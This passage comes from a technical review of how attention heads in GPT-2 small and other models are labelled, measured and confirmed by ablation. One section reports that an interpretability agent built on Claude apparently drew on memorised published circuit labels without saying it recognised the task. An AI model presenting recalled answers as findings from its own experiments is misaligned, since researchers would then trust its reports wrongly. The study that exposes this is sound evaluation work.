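| Anything else, classed as polysemantic | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues state in their abstract that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic. This figure includes all 130 heads outside the first row. A head with two clear groups of features fits the usual definition of polysemantic, but if one or two odd features out of ten don't count as a second job, the total is 122 heads, or 85%.

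The researchers used ablation to check one head, L10H2, for which two kinds of feature stood out. One copies a digit from earlier in the text, as in numbered image captions, and the other completes the random-looking characters at the end of web links. The researchers wrote prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 caused the largest average increase in loss on both tasks. L10H2 is also one of the backup name movers. Copying names and copying digits could be the same job, but completing a web link is hard to describe as copying, since the characters don't appear earlier in the prompt.

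Because most heads are polysemantic, the yes-or-no label is little help in identifying a head's type. If 81.9% of heads are polysemantic, the probability that three heads chosen at random are all polysemantic is about 0.55 (0.819 cubed). With the 90% figure, it is about 0.73. Finding that all three heads in a new class are polysemantic would therefore reveal almost nothing about what distinguishes the class.

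Finding that a head seems to have a single job is rarer and more informative. Kissane and colleagues' table of notable heads marks 11 as possibly monosemantic. Eight of these are among the 36 heads that have labels in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*: three of the ten previous-token heads, three of the six induction heads, one name mover (L9H9) and one backup name mover. The other three are among the 108 unlabelled heads. So 22% of the labelled heads are marked as possibly monosemantic, compared with 3% of the unlabelled ones.

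Selection probably explains part of this difference, because researchers are more likely to notice and label heads that behave consistently. The comparison still suggests that heads with a single apparent job are more common among previous-token and induction heads. None of the four S-inhibition heads has the mark, which is unsurprising in so small a group if 22% of labelled heads have it.

A graded count, such as the size of the largest group of related features among a head's top ten, might separate the types better. All ten of L6H9's features concern induction, and all ten of L4H11's concern the previous token. L0H5 has nine features for duplicate tokens, and L3H0 has eight. But L7H9, an S-inhibition head, also has eight related features, which concern reasoning and justification, with words such as "because" and "believe". The annotator's descriptions of the features separate L7H9 from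 L3H0 better than the score does.

A participation ratio, which estimates how many features effectively share a head's output, would remove the need for an annotator, but the annotator's descriptions would be lost. If the count is limited to ten features, a head with 12 jobs and a head with 50 can both look like ten unrelated features.

L7H9 also shows that a head's most prominent features may not include the job in its label. Its prominent features relate to reasoning and justification, which don't suggest that it steers attention away from a repeated name. Its role in IOI may be a small part of what it does on ordinary text, or the autoencoder for layer 7 may have missed the relevant features.

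### One broad job or many narrow ones

Kissane and colleagues describe their percentage as a lower bound. They reason that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has more than one job, while ten related features don't prove that it has only one. This argument holds only if it is clear what counts as unrelated.

Two heads from the survey show the difficulty. L8H1's ten features each copy a preposition, such as "with", "from" or "to", and the survey lists the head as possibly monosemantic, with the single job of moving prepositions. L5H10's ten features each respond to a particular subject and promote words related to it. The annotator classed this head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated. Yet each head seems to do one kind of thing with ten different inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that L5H10 could be described as a general context head. If enough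 decisions like this had gone the other way, the share of polysemantic heads would be lower than 81.9%.

L10H7 is the strongest case for describing a head broadly. McDougall and colleagues argue that this negative name mover has one general job, which they call copy suppression. If earlier components predict a token that occurs in the context, L10H7 lowers that token's logit. In the IOI sentence, that token happens to be a name.

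Somebody who tested L10H7 separately on names, colours and cities might list three jobs, and each new kind of word would add another. Copy suppression would explain all these results with one rule. L10H7 isn't among the 11 heads the survey marks as possibly monosemantic, which is another reason to doubt that the survey gives a true lower bound. The better test of a broad label is whether it predicts the head's behaviour on text that nobody used to devise the label.

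The S-inhibition heads raise the same question. Wang and colleagues left open how the model represents the position signal that these heads pass on. Kissane and colleagues found features in layer 5 that respond to a repeated name according to whether its first mention came before or after "and". To check this, they altered the output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John":

1. They took the output from prompts with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference that it would lose if they set the output to zero.
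2. They took the output from prompts that differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and". The model kept about 43%. With five other replacements, including "plus" and a comma, it kept between 29% and 68%.

So the signal depends much more on the word "and" than on the distance between the names. This also explains why the effect of L8H6, one of the S-inhibition heads, changes with word order. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", L8H6 makes the name mover L9H9 attend less to the "John" after "and". If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", L8H6 makes L9H9 attend more to "Mary", which now follows "and".

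L8H6 can be described as passing on which side of "and" the repeated name was on. The name mover's weights then turn this information into more or less attention. This description is simpler than saying the head has two jobs, suppressing the subject and promoting the right answer. The label "S-inhibition" describes the result for only one of the two word orders.

The label "induction head" can also be too broad. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues noticed that L5H1's features mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. In their test on random tokens, L5H1's induction score was below 0.3 with one matching token and rose above 0.7 with longer matches, while L5H5 already scored about 0.7 with one.

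They then found real text where L5H1 was responding to a longer match and changed one token so that only the last token still matched. L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43. Standard tests repeat a long string exactly, so nearly every position has a long match and both heads pass.

### Units smaller than a head

If a head does several jobs, one can try to label its parts. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, gives one possible set of parts. It writes a head's OV circuit as a sum of simple pieces:

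$$W_{OV} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the residual stream along one direction $v_r$, writes along another direction $u_r$ and has a strength $\sigma_r$. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions. The QK circuit divides in the same way. Each circuit has at most 64 pieces, or 65 for the OV circuit if its constant terms are included.

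Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used this to find which pieces GPT-2 small needs for a task. They gave every piece in the attention heads and MLPs a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, where 0 removes its normal contribution. They then adjusted the values to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_r m_r$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and the second penalises keeping many pieces. On IOI, the masked model kept about 9% of the pieces, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. The name movers and S-inhibition heads had some of the highest mask values.

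In the name mover L9H6, one direction separates names from verbs, with an average value of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". Another responds strongly to names, often more to the first mention than to later ones. A third gives the first token of the text a value 20 to 25 times as large as that of any other token.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi regard these as separate computations in one head, but the computations could equally well be parts of a single job. A head that moves names has to distinguish names from other words, and it may need somewhere to put its attention when there is no name to move. The authors also didn't establish how each direction affects the model's output, as they acknowledge. L9H6 may well be polysemantic, but these directions aren't good evidence for it.

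Studying pieces of a head is better for finding connections that disappear when averaged over the whole head. *Talking Heads* (2024) scored how strongly single pieces of earlier heads align with the query of L9H9. The highest-scoring pieces included ones from L6H1, L6H2, L6H7 and L8H3, none of which belongs to the original IOI circuit. Strengthening the piece from L8H3 made L9H9 attend more to whatever L8H3 attended to, though not consistently.

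Singular value decomposition splits a matrix using its weights alone, so the model may not use the resulting pieces separately. *Weights Read and Write Features* instead learns its components from the model's activity on text. Each component has a direction it reads, a direction it writes and a gate that determines which tokens it is active on. The study trained 6,144 components for each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices, or 442,368 in total.

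Some of these components correspond to steps in the IOI circuit. In the induction head L5H5, one query component is active on names and one key component is active on tokens that follow names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppresses the head's induction pattern. In L8H6, deleting another pair largely removes the head's attention to the repeated name. These edits are stronger evidence than the descriptions of L9H6's directions because they show how each pair affects the head's attention when the model runs.

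The components aren't always specific enough. The key component in L5H5 responds to a token after any name, while the circuit needs to find the token after "John". The researchers also found several components with similar behaviour that they only partly understand.

Researchers choose how many of these components or sparse autoencoder features to train, so the number of them is not a natural count of a head's jobs. Dividing a matrix into twice as many components may double the number of descriptions without changing what the matrix does. Smaller units do allow more precise labels, however. For example, "This query and key component in L8H6 makes it attend to the repeated name" can be true whatever else L8H6 does.

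### Jobs shared between heads

Sometimes the right unit of analysis is larger than a head. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that is active inside questions beginning with "Which" and promotes a question mark. Several second-layer heads contribute to the feature, and none accounts for it alone. Together they mostly move information from the word "Which". When the feature is strongly active, that word explains more than 95% of the variation in its activity.

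Their survey of GPT-2 small would tend to miss a job like this, because it ranks features by how much they belong to one head. A head that contributes a little to many shared features could appear to do only the few things it does alone.

In a language model, it is hard to tell whether a confusing head is polysemantic or part of a group, because nobody knows in advance what the model should be computing. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by several independent hidden processes. The model has to keep track of all the processes to predict the next token. The correct update for each process can be worked out mathematically, and the model stores the processes in separate parts of the residual stream.

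Some heads specialised in a single process, but others combined to handle one process or contributed to several. This happened because the task determines only the sum of what the heads write. Suppose the correct update requires a total weight of 0.6 on the previous token. One head could supply all of it, or two could supply 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.9 and −0.3. The residual stream receives the same total each time, so all of these arrangements work equally well for the task.

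The arrangement that emerged depended on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training. Two models could therefore carry out the same computation with heads that do different numbers of jobs. If language models behave similarly, the number of jobs a head does may depend more on how training happened to divide the work than on the head's type.

The paper proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into one part of the residual stream. This measure can match the predicted computation even when no individual head's pattern makes sense. In that case, the label applies to the group of heads and the information they update together. To apply the measure to a language model, researchers would first have to identify the relevant part of the stream, which is easy with the artificial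 sequences but not with ordinary text.

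## Testing whether a measure separates one head type from the rest

A measure can describe a few well-known heads correctly and still be no help in finding others of the same type. A fair test has five steps:

1. Fix the labels, using evidence from interventions.
2. Choose the heads to compare them with.
3. Compute the measure for every head, with its settings decided beforehand.
4. Report how well the measure separates the labelled heads from the others.
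5. Apply the same measure and threshold to a model that played no part in choosing them.

### Labels and comparison heads

Researchers have to choose the labels before testing a measure because changing even one label can alter the result. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* started from Wang and colleagues' labels and revised three of the classes using its own scores. It replaced the duplicate-token head L0H10 with L0H5 and kept only two of the four induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9. Either set of labels is defensible, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the set that makes the measure look better.

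Head labels in less-studied models need checking before they are used to test a measure. Earlier work labelled L2H6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) examined it on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

The choice of comparison heads determines how hard the test is. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, are mostly distinct from induction heads, but that in most models their induction scores are at around the 90th to 95th percentile. An induction score could therefore separate induction heads well from randomly chosen heads but poorly from function-vector heads.

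The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are too varied to count as name movers, but counting them as comparison heads would penalise a measure that correctly detects name copying. The simplest option is to leave them out of both groups and report their scores separately.

### AUC, precision and recall

The usual summary of separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve for name movers, one lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest. At each point, one plots the share of name movers above the threshold against the share of other heads above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen name mover scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, with ties counting half:

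$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|R|} \sum_{h \in T} \sum_{g \in R} \left( \mathbb{1}[m(h) > m(g)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[m(h) = m(g)] \right)$$

Here *T* is the set of labelled heads, *R* is the set of comparison heads and *m* is the measure. Random ordering gives an AUC of 0.5. Gong and colleagues used this scale for backup heads. Three name movers and 141 other heads form 423 pairs, so an AUC of 0.9 means that about 42 pairs are in the wrong order.

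AUC does not account for how rare the type is. Someone labelling heads also needs to know the precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged heads that have the type. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of heads of that type that the measure flags. Specificity is the share of other heads that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a test for name movers has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On average it flags 2.7 of the 3 name movers and 7.05 of the 141 other heads, so

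$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9 \times 3}{0.9 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 141} = \frac{2.7}{9.75} \approx 0.28$$

The test flags about ten heads, and fewer than three of them are name movers. The specificity would have to be about 98% for half of the flagged heads to be name movers. In a model with 384 heads but still three name movers, the original test would have a precision of 12%.

Recall is also hard to estimate with only three labelled name movers. A measure that detects 37% of name movers in general would find all three about one time in twenty.

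### Controlling for depth

All the name movers are in late layers, so any measure that rises with depth will seem to separate them from the other heads. Ranking the heads of GPT-2 small by layer number alone, with the latest first, gives an AUC of 0.83 for name movers.

A permutation test measures how often randomly assigned labels would do as well as the real ones. There are 487,344 ways to choose 3 heads from 144. Layer number separates 15,272 of these sets from the other heads at least as well as it separates the real name movers, which gives a p-value of 0.03. Layer number therefore passes the usual 0.05 threshold, although it can't distinguish any two heads in the same layer.

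The solution is to shuffle the labels only within layers. Two name movers are in layer 9 and one is in layer 10, so every random arrangement must also have two heads from layer 9 and one from layer 10:

$$\binom{12}{2} \times \binom{12}{1} = 66 \times 12 = 792$$

The layer number does equally well in all 792 arrangements, so its p-value is now 1. The smallest possible p-value is 1/792, or about 0.0013. Shuffling over all heads allows values as low as 0.000002, but then any separation due to depth counts in the measure's favor. This matters especially for fan-out, the number of later heads that read a head's output, because a head in layer 11 has no later heads.

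The limit depends on how many labelled heads a class has and how they are spread over the layers:

| Class | Labelled heads by layer | Arrangements within layers | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 1 in layer 2, 1 in layer 4 | 144 | 0.0069 |
| Negative name mover | 1 in layer 10, 1 in layer 11 | 144 | 0.0069 |
| Duplicate token | 2 in layer 0, 1 in layer 3 | 792 | 0.0013 |
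| Name mover | 2 in layer 9, 1 in layer 10 | 792 | 0.0013 |
| Induction | 3 in layer 5, 1 in layer 6 | 2,640 | 0.0004 |
| S-inhibition | 2 in layer 7, 2 in layer 8 | 4,356 | 0.0002 |

### Trying many measures on few heads

Structural measures take little compute, so a researcher can easily try dozens and report the best. If someone tests 20 useless and independent measures at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 measures the threshold becomes 0.00125, and even a perfect ranking of the three name movers would fail, because its p-value is 0.00126.

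The number of tests in a Bonferroni correction includes every test the researcher tried. Three versions of fan-out with different cut-offs, each tested on four classes, make 12 tests. The correction is stricter than necessary when the versions are closely related, but ignoring the failed attempts is worse.

### Repeating the test on another model

A threshold chosen on one model may fit only that model, so it should be tested on others. Yongzhong Xu did this for induction heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, using a threshold chosen on Pythia 410M of 50 times the attention the induction target would get if attention were spread evenly. He applied it unchanged to three other models and compared the damage from ablating the heads above it with the damage from ablating larger sets. The heads above the threshold accounted for 94% of the full effect in Pythia 1B, 95% in OLMo 1B and all of it in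 OLMoE.

That is good transfer, but induction heads have the same defining attention pattern in every model. The classes in the IOI circuit may not carry over so easily. According to Xu's companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), the kind of attention pattern that carries the causal signal for IOI differs between models. The labels for a second model therefore have to come from interventions on that model. Labelling its heads by their resemblance to heads in GPT-2 small would assume what is being tested.

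### Mean-field deviation

One recent measure has published ranks for enough known heads to run this test. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compare each head with its own average behaviour:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of web text. For each pair of common vocabulary entries *s* and *t*, record the average attention $W_{st}$ that the head gives from *s* to *t* when *t* is present. Also record $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head would write if it attended only to *t*.
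2. For a particular context *X*, predict the head's output at *s* by rescaling the averages for the entries in *X* so that they sum to one:

$$\hat{z}_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\, \mu_t$$

3. For each *s*, average the real outputs and the predicted outputs over all contexts, giving $\bar{z}_s$ and $\bar{\hat{z}}_s$.
4. Take one minus the cosine similarity of these two averages, and average the result over *s*:

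$$S = \operatorname{mean}_s \left[\, 1 - \cos(\bar{z}_s,\, \bar{\hat{z}}_s) \,\right]$$

They subtract the mean over all *s* from each vector before taking the cosine, so that an offset common to every token doesn't hide the differences.

Suppose a head at "to" gives "Mary" 0.3 of its attention on average when "Mary" is present, and gives "the" 0.1 on average when "the" is present. In a context with only those two words, the predicted attention is 0.75 for "Mary" and 0.25 for "the". A head scores high on *S* if its real output systematically differs from such predictions, which suggests that it uses information specific to the context.

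In GPT-2 small, the name movers L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 rank 11th, 12th and 18th of 144. The duplicate-token heads are near the other end, with L0H1 last, L0H10 seventh from last and L3H0 tenth from last. A table of average attention between words predicts the attention of duplicate-token heads well because they attend to copies of the same word.

Adler and colleagues don't treat the measure as a classifier, but one can calculate the results from their ranks. The comparison within layers uses only the 31 pairs in which both heads are in the same layer:

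| Test | AUC, all heads | p-value, all heads | AUC, within layers | p-value, within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers score high | 0.92 | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.016 |
| Duplicate-token heads score low | 0.97 | 0.0002 | 0.87 | 0.028 |
| The same, with L0H5 in place of L0H10 | 0.98 | 0.00006 | 0.97 | 0.004 |

Among the name movers, L9H9 and L9H6 rank second and third in layer 9, and L10H0 ranks second in layer 10, so their ranks sum to 7. Of the 792 possible arrangements, 13 have a sum of 7 or less, which gives a within-layer p-value of 0.016. The AUC hardly changes when heads are compared only within their layers, so depth explains little of the separation. The evidence is still much weaker than the p-value for all heads suggests, and the within-layer p-value would stay below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for at most three tests.

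Depth matters more for the duplicate-token heads, since seven of the fifteen lowest-scoring heads are in layer 0. The last row shows that changing one label, by replacing L0H10 with L0H5 as the projection-kernel study did, reduces the p-value from 0.028 to 0.004. All the p-values are one-sided, so a researcher who hadn't predicted the direction should double them.

The measure would still be a poor detector of name movers. Whatever the cut-off, its precision never exceeds 17%, which it reaches with two name movers among the top 12 heads and again with three among the top 18. Five of the top seven heads instead write information about position. The rest of the top 20 includes two backup name movers and three induction heads. (Adler and colleagues' text puts three of the four IOI induction heads in the top 20, but their list has only L5H5 and L6H9 from that circuit. The third induction head,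 L7H10, isn't in it.)

Adler and colleagues suggest that the ranking reflects two stages of retrieval. Some heads mark every position by a fixed rule, such as "record the previous token", and score low because averages predict their behavior. Later heads use those marks to look something up, and score high because the result depends on the context. The low-scoring examples include the previous-token heads L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5. However, the two previous-token heads that path patching linked to the IOI circuit's induction heads, L2H2 and L4H11, are not in the bottom 15. The four S-inhibition heads are in neither the top 20 nor the bottom 15, so the two-stage account doesn't identify them.

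The ranking is very stable. Adler and colleagues computed it separately on two halves of the text and got a correlation of 0.999. They also ran it on Gemma-2-2B, where five of the fifteen lowest-scoring heads attend noticeably to repeated tokens. Gemma has no comparable labels from interventions, so this finding only partly supports the duplicate-token result. Four of the fifteen heads, including one of the five that attend to repeated tokens, seem to carry information about tasks demonstrated in the prompt. A low score on ordinary text therefore doesn't mean that a head never does context-specific work.

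Their attempt to identify L6H2, which ranks fourth, shows the risk of testing many heads. Names of months seemed to raise its deviation (p = 0.00014), but when they checked all 144 heads, they found stronger effects in L3H1 and L9H10. When they compared individual occurrences, L6H2's deviation was only 0.007 higher for months (p = 0.75). They left L6H2 unlabeled. The original result would have led to a misleading label, even though it would have passed a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads.

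### Xu's spectral measure

Xu's measure in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is based on how varied a head's output is. He collects the head's output at the same position in many examples and stacks the vectors into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$. These show how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. He then computes

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

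PR is 1 if the head writes along the same direction in every example, and 20 if its output is spread evenly over 20 directions. In a small model that Xu trained to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text, the PR of four heads rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task.

The quantity Xu calls a participation ratio (PR) is the exponential of an entropy. The standard participation ratio is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which gives less weight to minor directions, so values from the two formulas aren't interchangeable. For example, if one direction has a share of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, Xu's formula gives 1.74 and the standard one gives 1.23.

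To rank heads, Xu adds up the measure over training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\mathrm{PR}_t - 1,\, 0)\; \Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

where *t* runs over saved checkpoints of the model. This favours heads whose output remains varied for much of training. It also means that the method needs those checkpoints. Xu's 124-million-parameter model has the same layout as GPT-2 small but is a separately trained replica, so Wang and colleagues' labels don't apply to its heads.

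In that replica, 28 of the 30 highest-ranked heads attended strongly to one of six standard targets, such as the previous token or the current one, which Xu reports as 93% precision. This figure measures agreement with attention patterns, not with labels from interventions, and it needs to be compared with the rate among heads outside the top 30. About 29 of the model's 144 heads attended strongly to the first token, which is one of the six targets, and none of these were in the top 30. At least a quarter of the remaining heads would therefore also have counted as correct.

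Xu also concludes that 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model. He counted these heads among the top-ranked ones and divided by the total number of heads. But he examined only the top 20.8% of heads in each model, so the share could not have been higher than that. The share is stable across model sizes partly because he examined the same proportion of heads in each model.

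The ranking is much weaker at finding the heads for a particular task. In Pythia 410M, only three of the 11 heads above Xu's induction threshold were among the top 30 of 384, compared with about one expected by chance. This gives a recall of 27% and a precision of 10%. In models of around a billion parameters, general-purpose heads from the first two layers dominate the top of the ranking. Xu acknowledges these limitations and recommends the measure only as a general indicator of specialisation, followed by an attention test for the task and then ablation.

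### Labels that language models have memorised

Researchers increasingly use language models to describe what attention heads do, but those models may have been trained on the published descriptions. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designed experiments on the heads of a known circuit and described each head. GPT-5 then matched these descriptions to the published ones. Across six tasks, including IOI, the agent seemed competitive with human researchers.

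They then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. It listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number and described what they do, but it also made mistakes, such as including L1H4 and L2H2 among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. This recall was not obvious from the agent's work, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the published terms, and still got some heads wrong.

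Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the results. Below that level accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it remembered the answer. Agreement with the IOI labels is therefore not good evidence that an automated method can label unfamiliar heads.

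Renumbering the heads within each layer would make memorised head numbers useless without changing the model's output, because the model adds the heads' outputs together. An agent could still recognise the prompts, so unpublished circuits would be a better test.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published descriptions. They swap the QK circuits of two heads, and separately their OV circuits, and measure how much the model's predictions change. Heads with the same role should be nearly interchangeable. They then score a grouping from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable its heads are with one another than with heads in other groups. Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The swaps are interventions, so this check doesn't replace a structural measure, but it could help establish the labels used to test one.

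The problem also affects measures that involve no language model, since anyone who designs a measure for GPT-2 small probably knows which heads are the name movers. Choosing the formula before computing it gives some protection, but testing the measure on a different model is better.

### Fan-out and polysemanticity as untested classifiers

No published study seems to have tested either fan-out or polysemanticity as a classifier of head types. *Talking Heads* comes closest for fan-out. It reports rediscovering the IOI circuit from the weights by scoring connections between heads, without using information about what the heads do. But this doesn't show that a head's number of connections identifies its type.

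*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) comes closer to a direct test, but of a different measure. It estimates how much information is needed to specify a head's weights for a given improvement in the model's loss, and tracks this estimate over training. When the study grouped the heads by how their estimates changed, the groups matched types such as previous-token and induction heads. Those types were assigned based on the heads' behaviour, including where they attend, so the result doesn't show that the measure can find roles established by intervention.

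A study of fan-out and polysemanticity could use the labels for GPT-2 small as follows:

1. **Labels:** use the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads, and leave the backup and fuzzy heads out of both groups.
2. **Measures:** choose one version of each. For fan-out, this could be the number of later heads whose connection to the head exceeds a fixed composition score, a measure of how strongly one head's output aligns with what another reads. For polysemanticity, it could be the size of the largest related group among a head's top ten features, judged by annotators who can't see the head's number. A yes-or-no label wouldn't work because most heads count as polysemantic.
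3. **Predictions:** state them in advance. For instance, S-inhibition heads might have higher fan-out than other heads in their layers because their output steers several name movers, while name movers might have lower fan-out because they write mainly to the model's output.
4. **Analysis:** compare heads within layers, where every head has the same number of later heads. Report the AUC, precision, recall and permutation p-value, and show whether the measure adds anything to simple attention and copying scores.

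Two measures and two classes make four tests, so the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125. Name movers would pass only if their ranks within layers added up to 6 or less; a perfect sum is 4. The S-inhibition heads have more room for error. They could rank second and third in one layer and second and fourth in the other and still pass, with a p-value of 0.011.

The colour task in GPT-2 medium would be a good second test. Its published circuit has 27 heads in three groups, so its groups are larger on average than those in the IOI circuit. The IOI circuit in Pythia-160M has only 14 heads in seven groups, and at least one of its labels is doubtful.

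Training small models several times would provide more labelled heads. Xu trained six copies of his codeword model and used the spectral measure to identify between four and six heads in each, 29 in total. A new study would have to find such heads by ablation instead, so that the labels did not depend on the measure being tested.

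## Confirming a label by ablation, and checking it in other models

A structural measure identifies candidate heads. A researcher then tests whether the model uses them for the function their label describes by removing them and measuring what the model can no longer do. Removing any heads often does some damage, so the result means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing other heads.

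### The screen-and-ablate procedure

Xu sets out a procedure for this in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and extends it in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*:

1. Score every head on an attention pattern that the task seems to need. Keep the heads above a threshold, or the top few.
2. Ablate all of these heads at once and measure performance on the task.
3. Ablate the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. This is the matched-random control.
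4. Ablate every head in those layers, which gives the most damage that heads there can do.
5. Ablate each selected head on its own.

Xu's small codeword model, which has eight layers of 16 heads, gives a clear example. In one trained copy, his spectral measure had picked out four heads in layer 0. He removed them and tested the model on 2,000 codeword prompts and on ordinary text, where a higher loss means worse predictions:

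| Heads removed | Codeword accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.71 |
| The four selected heads | 15% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 85% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 13% | 3.96 |
| L0H15 only | 60% | 1.73 |
| L0H3 only | 83% | 1.71 |

The selected heads and the control heads mattered about equally for ordinary text, but only the selected heads mattered for finding the codeword. Without the control, the 15% could have meant that removing any four heads from layer 0 does similar damage.

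Testing the heads one at a time would have been misleading here. Removing L0H3 alone lowers the model's performance by about one percentage point, so the head looks useless. The losses from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 37 points, but removing them together lowers performance by 69 points. After a group ablation, single ablations can help show which heads contribute, but they can't replace the group test.

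One random control set isn't enough either. In Pythia 1B, Xu tested induction on random tokens, where the intact model got 4% of 2,000 prompts right. Ablating his first random control set raised this to 36%. Eight more random sets averaged 8%, ranging from 0.65% to 28%, and he could not find which heads in the first set had caused the jump. Low baselines also make relative effects look more reliable than they are. Removing the induction heads in OLMo 1B "destroyed" the ability, but the intact model had got only 20 of 2,000 prompts right.

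### Name movers and S-inhibition heads in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* applies the procedure to four tasks in three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE 1B-7B shares OLMo's training data but is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of 64 smaller networks and each token passes through only eight of them.

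For IOI, Xu used 500 prompts and defined two selectivity scores. Both use the attention from the final position *q*, averaged over prompts and written $\bar{A}$. IO is the position of "Mary", and S1 and S2 are the two positions of "John":

$$\text{name-mover selectivity} = \frac{\bar{A}(q \to \text{IO})}{\max\left(\bar{A}(q \to \text{S1}),\, \bar{A}(q \to \text{S2})\right)}$$

$$\text{S-inhibition selectivity} = \frac{\max\left(\bar{A}(q \to \text{S1}),\, \bar{A}(q \to \text{S2})\right)}{\max\left(\bar{A}(q \to \text{IO}),\, \varepsilon\right)}$$

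The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A head that gives 0.40 of its attention to "Mary", 0.05 to the first "John" and 0.10 to the second has a name-mover selectivity of 4 and an S-inhibition selectivity of 0.25.

An S-inhibition candidate must have a selectivity of at least 2 and give at least 0.1 of its attention to one mention of "John". Xu took the five of these heads that gave that mention the most attention. For name movers, he took the five heads with the highest selectivity and set no minimum attention, so a head that gave 0.004 to "Mary" and 0.001 to "John" would tie with the head above. Some of his candidates are weak. OLMo's best name-mover candidate has a selectivity of 4.3 and its fifth has 2.3, compared with 20 for Pythia's best, L13H1.

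Neither score tests what the heads write to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues used the name S-inhibition for heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". A negative name mover that attends to "John" and lowers its logit directly would also qualify under Xu's score, and he describes OLMo's heads as doing this. "Subject-attending head" would be a safer name for his candidates.

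He mean-ablated each set of five and compared the result with ten random sets. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation of the ten controls:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Five name-mover candidates removed | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads from the same layers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
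| Five S-inhibition candidates removed | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Previous-token heads removed | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads removed | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The name-mover candidates differ more clearly from the controls in OLMoE than in OLMo, though without the controls the two sets seem about equally important. OLMoE's result is 3.4 standard deviations below the control mean, while OLMo's is only 0.8 below, so OLMo's five candidates may matter no more than their neighbours. The S-inhibition results in Pythia and OLMo, at 3.9 and 2.7 standard deviations, are both stronger than OLMo's name-mover result.

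Xu usually reports the ratio of the two effects, which is 34 for OLMoE's name movers. This ratio is very sensitive to error in the control mean, which is close to zero. With ten control sets, the standard error of that mean is about 1.6 points, and a true mean of −2 would reduce the ratio to 9. Ten sets also can't give a permutation p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if ablating the selected heads does more damage than ablating any control set.

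### What accuracy misses

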